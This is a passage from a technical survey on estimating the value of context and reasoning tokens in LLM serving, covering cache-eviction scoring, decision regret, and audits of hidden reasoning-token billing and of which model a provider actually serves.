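| Coarse estimate only | Always keep the passage | 0.60 cents |
| Finer test that is right 80% of the time | Keep it if the test finds it useful | 0.84 cents |
| Perfect test | Keep it if it is useful | 1.20 cents |

The imperfect test improves the decision by 0.24 cents per request. If it costs 2 cents, it pays for itself once the result applies to at least nine similar requests. A perfect test at the same price would need only four. Detailed measurement therefore makes more sense for a system prompt or a tool description that appears in thousands of requests than for a passage retrieved once.

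A test is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. If the coarse estimate had given a 90% chance that the passage was useful, a negative result from the imperfect test would still leave a 69% chance, so the operator would keep the passage anyway. Refinement is most useful for borderline cases with a lot at stake, as in the methods that remove whole paragraphs first and then examine only the promising ones. The citation detector is also worth nothing when both errors are equally harmful. It needs only two forward passes per claim, but the best decision is to issue no warnings whatever it finds.

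Measuring smaller units can also take disproportionately more answers. Suppose removing a passage lowers the accuracy of newly generated answers by 20 percentage points, and its ten sentences contribute equally and independently. Removing one sentence then lowers accuracy by only 2 points. Measuring an effect a tenth as large with the same relative precision takes about 100 times as many answers, so measuring all ten sentences separately would take about 1,000 times as many as measuring the passage.

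The computation used for a measurement could instead be used to improve the answer. *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar comparison for systems that generate several reasoning traces and take a majority vote. Once additional votes hardly change the result, using the tokens for a short review of each existing trace can improve accuracy more. If a full trace takes 8,000 tokens and a review takes 800, one more trace uses as many tokens as ten reviews. The reviews are the better use of those tokens only if they correct more answers than they spoil, and by enough to improve accuracy more than the extra vote would.

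## What would make value estimates transparent enough for online use?

A value estimate can save more than it takes to compute and still be of little use to those who depend on it. A serving system must have the estimate before it evicts a cache entry or cuts a passage. The operator needs to know how often the estimates are wrong and how much damage the errors do. A user who pays for hidden reasoning needs a way to check the provider's figures, directly or through an auditor.

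### Estimates that arrive in time

Wu and Deng set five requirements for an estimator that runs while a system serves requests:

- It adds almost no time to reading the prompt or writing the answer.
- It still works when the context contains very many tokens.
- It uses no information from the future, such as the finished answer or the user's reaction.
- It fits the way the hardware batches requests and stores the KV cache.
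- It is accurate enough to improve the decision at hand, even if the values themselves are rough.

Exact leave-one-out measurement is too slow for online use. It also needs a response to score, but the system has to decide what to evict before that response exists. LORE-KV avoids the second problem by sampling possible continuations, but this adds to the delay.

Suppose a service promises to deliver 99% of tokens within 50 milliseconds, and generation alone takes 46. Estimating values and choosing what to evict then have to fit into the remaining four milliseconds. If they don't, Wu and Deng recommend simple rules computed in advance. They also advise against token-level valuation when prompts are short and alike, or when treating tokens in a batch differently would slow the GPU down by more than it saves. They believe these conditions cover a large part of real traffic, but give no figures.

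They also sketch a scoring scheme for vLLM, a serving program that stores the KV cache in pages of fixed size. Each page gets a price:

price of page = (sum of estimated token values) / (size of page) − μ · pressure

Pressure is the harm that keeping the page does to other requests, for example by leaving less memory for them, and μ sets its weight. The system evicts the lowest-scoring pages first, and the bookkeeping should add no more than about 1% to processing time. Scoring pages instead of tokens means far fewer decisions. But the formula adds up token values supplied by a proxy, so the proxy's errors carry over into the page scores, including the usual problems with redundant text.

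### Judging a score by its decisions

Researchers often test a proxy by how well it correlates with exact values. Wu and Deng would instead look at the decisions it leads to and measure the decision regret:

regret = net value of the best choice − net value of the choice the system made

Suppose a cache contains 100 blocks of text and the system has to evict ten. One block contains the instruction "Never reveal a customer's address", and losing it would lower task performance by 50 points. The other 99 blocks are worth 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99 points, and the losses are additive. Score A puts the 99 ordinary blocks in the right order but ranks the instruction last. Score B ranks the instruction first and the other blocks at random.

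| | Rank correlation with the true values | Expected loss from evicting ten blocks | Decision regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1.00 | 0.55 points | 0 |
| Score A | 0.94 | 50.45 points | 49.90 points |
| Score B | About 0.03 | 5.00 points | 4.45 points |

Score A looks almost perfect, but its regret is 11 times that of Score B. An ordinary correlation, which accounts for the size of the values, would reveal the mistake. It would be −0.12 if Score A gave every ordinary block its true value and the instruction zero. But if the test prompts contained no such instruction, Score A would look perfect by either measure.

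Regret is harder to calculate than a correlation because it requires knowing the best choice, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten blocks out of 100. An operator can instead replay past requests and compare the score's choices with those of other methods, or with the full cache. A comparison with the full cache includes the loss that any method would cause by keeping less text.

Regret is also specific to the decision for which it is measured. Wu and Deng note that the right signal for evicting cache entries may be wrong for setting prices, choosing a model or deciding how long to reason. Low regret in one use is therefore no reason to trust the score in another.

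### Are the errors predictable?

Errors that always affect the same kind of text are worse than random ones, because they don't average out over many requests. Wu and Deng claim that four families of scores have biases of this sort:

| Score | Overvalues | Undervalues |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Words that keep nearby text coherent | Distant instructions and safety constraints |
| Gradients | Tokens with large activations in early layers | Turning points in meaning, such as negations and conditions |
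| Sampled Shapley values | Redundant tokens that appear in many samples | Rare but decisive reasoning steps |
| Cache-eviction scores | Tokens that help predict the next token | Text that shapes the whole response, such as a system prompt |

These claims come without experiments, so they are best treated as hypotheses. Some earlier results bear on them indirectly. Go and Park found that attention at the first generated token was a poor guide to the rest of a response when that token was only formatting. This fits the idea that scores tied to the next token miss what matters later in the response. But AT2 used attention to predict the effects of removal well once it had learned which heads to rely on, so any bias probably depends on how a method uses attention.

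The claim about Shapley values confuses how the value is defined with how it is estimated. Any credit for redundant tokens comes from the Shapley value itself, because sampling random orders gives an unbiased estimate of it.

A direct test for bias against distant instructions would place the same instruction at different distances from the question and measure the effect of removing each sentence. The tester would put the scores and the measured effects on the same scale, subtract each effect from its score, and average the differences for each type of text, keeping their signs. If the scores were biased, the average for instructions would be negative and become more negative with distance. A single average over all types of text could hide this bias, just as it would have hidden how often the summaries in Salle and colleagues' study lost instructions about how to work.

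### What an outsider can change

Most ways of measuring the value of a reasoning step require its text, which the large commercial providers don't give customers. The table compares Anthropic's rules for recent Claude models, from its *Thinking* documentation, with OpenAI's rules for the older GPT-5.5.

| | Claude 5 and later | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | Never shown | Never shown |
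| Summary of the reasoning | Only on request | Only on request |
| Billing | All reasoning tokens, as output | All reasoning tokens, as output |
| Reasoning that the customer can send back in later calls | An encrypted copy, which must stay unchanged | Reasoning items, with an encrypted version available |
| Controls | Effort level, token limit, and an off switch on some models | Effort level, including none, and a token limit |

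The summary can't replace the trace. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary and the reasoning model never receives it, so deleting a sentence from the summary can't show what the corresponding step contributed. Customers can't insert a new step either. If the summary is switched off, Anthropic's server restores the original reasoning from the encrypted copy and ignores any text the customer has added. Several recent Claude models may also refuse to write their internal reasoning into the answer.

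An outsider can still change the prompt, sample new answers and compare effort levels. Suppose accuracy on the same questions rises from 70% at low effort to 76% at high effort. The six-point gain is an estimate of the higher setting's value on those questions, but it doesn't show which steps helped. The gain also may not come entirely from the reasoning, because Anthropic's effort setting affects the whole response.

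A token limit can't isolate the later steps either. A response that reaches the limit ends there, so it doesn't show what the model would have answered if it had stopped reasoning halfway. OpenAI warns that a response can reach the limit before any visible text appears, in which case the customer pays for reasoning and gets no answer.

Hidden tokens can make up most of a bill. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, started by meharaz733, gives the example of a response with 3,000 reasoning tokens and 300 visible ones. The customer pays the output rate for all 3,300, so 91% of the output charge is for text that nobody outside the company can read.

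### Checking the number of tokens

Even when the text is visible, users can't tell from it how many tokens the model generated. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that generates "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A dishonest provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The user would then pay twice as much for the same word and get no more value from it.

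They prove that charging by the character removes this incentive. If the price of a text is the sum of its tokens' prices, the incentive disappears only if each character has a fixed price wherever it occurs. This is because the price has to be the same however the provider splits the text, and every single character is also a token, so a longer token must cost exactly as much as its characters would separately.

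A provider that charges $10 per million tokens, with an average of four characters per token, could charge $2.50 per million characters and earn about the same overall. Its profit would vary from text to text, because its costs would still depend on the number of tokens. Pricing by the character wouldn't let users check the charge for hidden reasoning, since they can't see the characters to count them.

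*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) proposes a statistical audit of the token counts that providers report. A trusted third party sends queries one after another, estimates how many tokens each returned text should contain, and compares this estimate with the number the provider reported. The auditor combines the differences into a running score that starts at 1. If the provider is honest, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a game that doesn't favour the gambler, and it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An auditor who makes accusations only above 20 will therefore rarely accuse an honest provider. The paper also proves that the audit always detects misreporting eventually.

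Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, audit reasoning that the user can't see:

1. The provider divides the trace into blocks and converts every token and block into a vector, using a model that the auditor chose.
2. It computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, for each token's vectors. It then combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains. Changing any token would change this final hash, so handing it to the auditor commits the provider to the whole list.
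3. The user picks some tokens at random. The provider reveals their vectors and the hashes needed to recompute the final one, and the auditor checks that the result matches.
4. Two small neural networks judge whether the chosen tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer.

If the sampled blocks fail, the user picks more, and the auditor flags the response if no round succeeds. The better version of CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated responses on average when fabricated tokens outnumbered real ones by three to one, but only 40.1% when 10% of tokens were fabricated. The provider also has to cooperate, since it creates the vectors and hashes.

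*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) introduces PALACE, which predicts the number of reasoning tokens from the question and answer, without access to the reasoning trace. It can only expose large discrepancies, because a model may reach the same answer with very different amounts of reasoning.

*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested CoIn, PALACE and the statistical audit, and found that a dishonest provider could defeat all three because it controls the evidence they use. The paper does not show that any provider has done this.

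Stronger checks would need evidence from outside the provider's control. Secure hardware could count the tokens in a visible response and sign the total. For hidden reasoning, the evidence would also have to show that the model generated those tokens while answering. That evidence could come from hardware that certifies the whole computation, a cryptographic proof, or a third party that reruns the model. Hoque and colleagues discuss the hardware and cryptographic options but do not build them.

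### Checking which model ran

The value of a passage or instruction depends on the model, so an operator who measures it on one model needs to know that the provider serves the same one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a finding that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the original weights. The paper's test identifies a model by sending it an everyday question many times and comparing the distribution of its one-token answers with a reference. A customer can run this test without the provider's help.

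*DiFR* (2025) is more sensitive but requires a trusted copy of the model. The checker replays the provider's output with the same random seed and looks for tokens that the trusted copy would not have produced. Within 300 output tokens, this almost perfectly identified 4-bit quantization, which saves memory by storing the weights less precisely.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a small record of the model's internal computation. Every 32 tokens, it encodes the 128 largest entries of the last hidden state in 258 bytes. A validator with the same weights processes the finished text in one pass and compares the results. The method uses the largest entries because rounding affects them least.

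When the same model ran on different hardware and software, at most 28 of the 128 entries differed in their exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its scale. Adding a short instruction to always praise tacos made at least 67 differ, so a threshold of 38 separates the two cases. In tests, the method caught every run that used a different model, an altered prompt or lower precision than claimed, and it raised no false alarms.

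Ong and colleagues did not test whether TOPLOC can detect a compressed KV cache. This is a significant gap for value estimates, because a provider that evicts cache entries based on a bad score could change the answers without the customer knowing. TOPLOC can't detect speculative decoding, in which a smaller model drafts the text, and it may miss very small changes to a prompt or model.

The validator needs the model's weights, which companies with closed models keep secret. A cryptographic proof could in principle remove this need, but it takes far too much computation. Ong and colleagues calculate that one such system would need about 23 days to produce a proof for 2,000 output tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model.

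### A verified count is not a verified value

An auditor might prove that the right model generated 3,000 reasoning tokens for a request. If the model would have given the same answer after 500, the other 2,500 were genuine and correctly billed but didn't change the answer. Hoque and colleagues explicitly exclude honest over-reasoning from token-count auditing because the provider did the work.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) argues for a higher standard, in which audits also assess whether the hidden tokens contributed substantively to the output. CoIn's second check measures whether they are relevant to the answer, not whether they contributed to it. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the check classified about 12% of genuine reasoning blocks as unrelated to the answer. A language model that read those blocks agreed in 36.7% of cases. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that some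 real reasoning has no bearing on how the model derives the answer.

A judgment about a reasoning step's value may be right, but the step's relevance can't establish that. An abandoned approach may look unrelated and still have led the model to a better one, while a restatement of the answer looks highly relevant and may add nothing. To tell whether a step helped, someone has to compare what happens with and without it.

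Value and price can also change separately. A user's net benefit is the value of the text minus its price. Misreporting the tokens in "Damascus" reduces that benefit by raising the price without changing the value. Wu and Deng add that a provider may charge more at busy times for tokens of only moderate value. They want providers to supply evidence of the number and type of tokens charged, the pricing rule, and compliance with the stated serving policies, none of which concerns the tokens' value.

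A provider could support such a claim without publishing its traces. For example, an auditor could choose 200 past requests at random and have the provider stop each trace a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, forcing 50 short answers at each point (30,000 in total). The results would show how much accuracy the later reasoning added on average, but not the value of single steps. The auditor would also need proof that the provider had run the test honestly.

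### A disclosure record

Wu and Deng recommend that any definition of token value state the objective, the alternative used for comparison, the time horizon and the resource limits. An operator who relies on a score also needs to know its error, its cost and how anyone tested it. For a score that decides which cache pages to evict, a record could look like this, with invented figures:

| Entry | Example |
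|---|---|
| Unit | One page of 16 cached tokens |
| Intervention | Evict the page after the model has read the whole prompt, and keep all other tokens at their original positions |
| Outcome | Whether the next reply passes the operator's automatic checks |
| Error | On 2,000 requests, 1.2 percentage points fewer replies passed than with the full cache (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.2); the replica floor was 4% |
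| Cost | 0.3 milliseconds per generated token in the slowest 1% of cases; 6,000 replies for testing |
| Validation | The system evicted none of 60 instructions that testers had placed early in long conversations; the auditor can rerun the tests on the same model version with the same cache size |

The record should include the intervention entry because a harmless eviction doesn't show that the text was never needed in the prompt. For a prompt compressor, the record should also link each piece of the shortened text to its source.

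The outcome entry determines how far ahead value is measured. Testing only the next reply can't show whether the system evicts information the user will ask about ten messages later.

Even if none of 60 test instructions is evicted, the true eviction rate could also be as high as about 5%. In a service where 10,000 conversations a day contain such an instruction, that would mean up to about 500 lost instructions a day. The operator would need about 300 test instructions with no evictions to lower that upper limit to 1%. If the instruction protects customers' addresses, those extra tests are more valuable than a slightly better average correlation.
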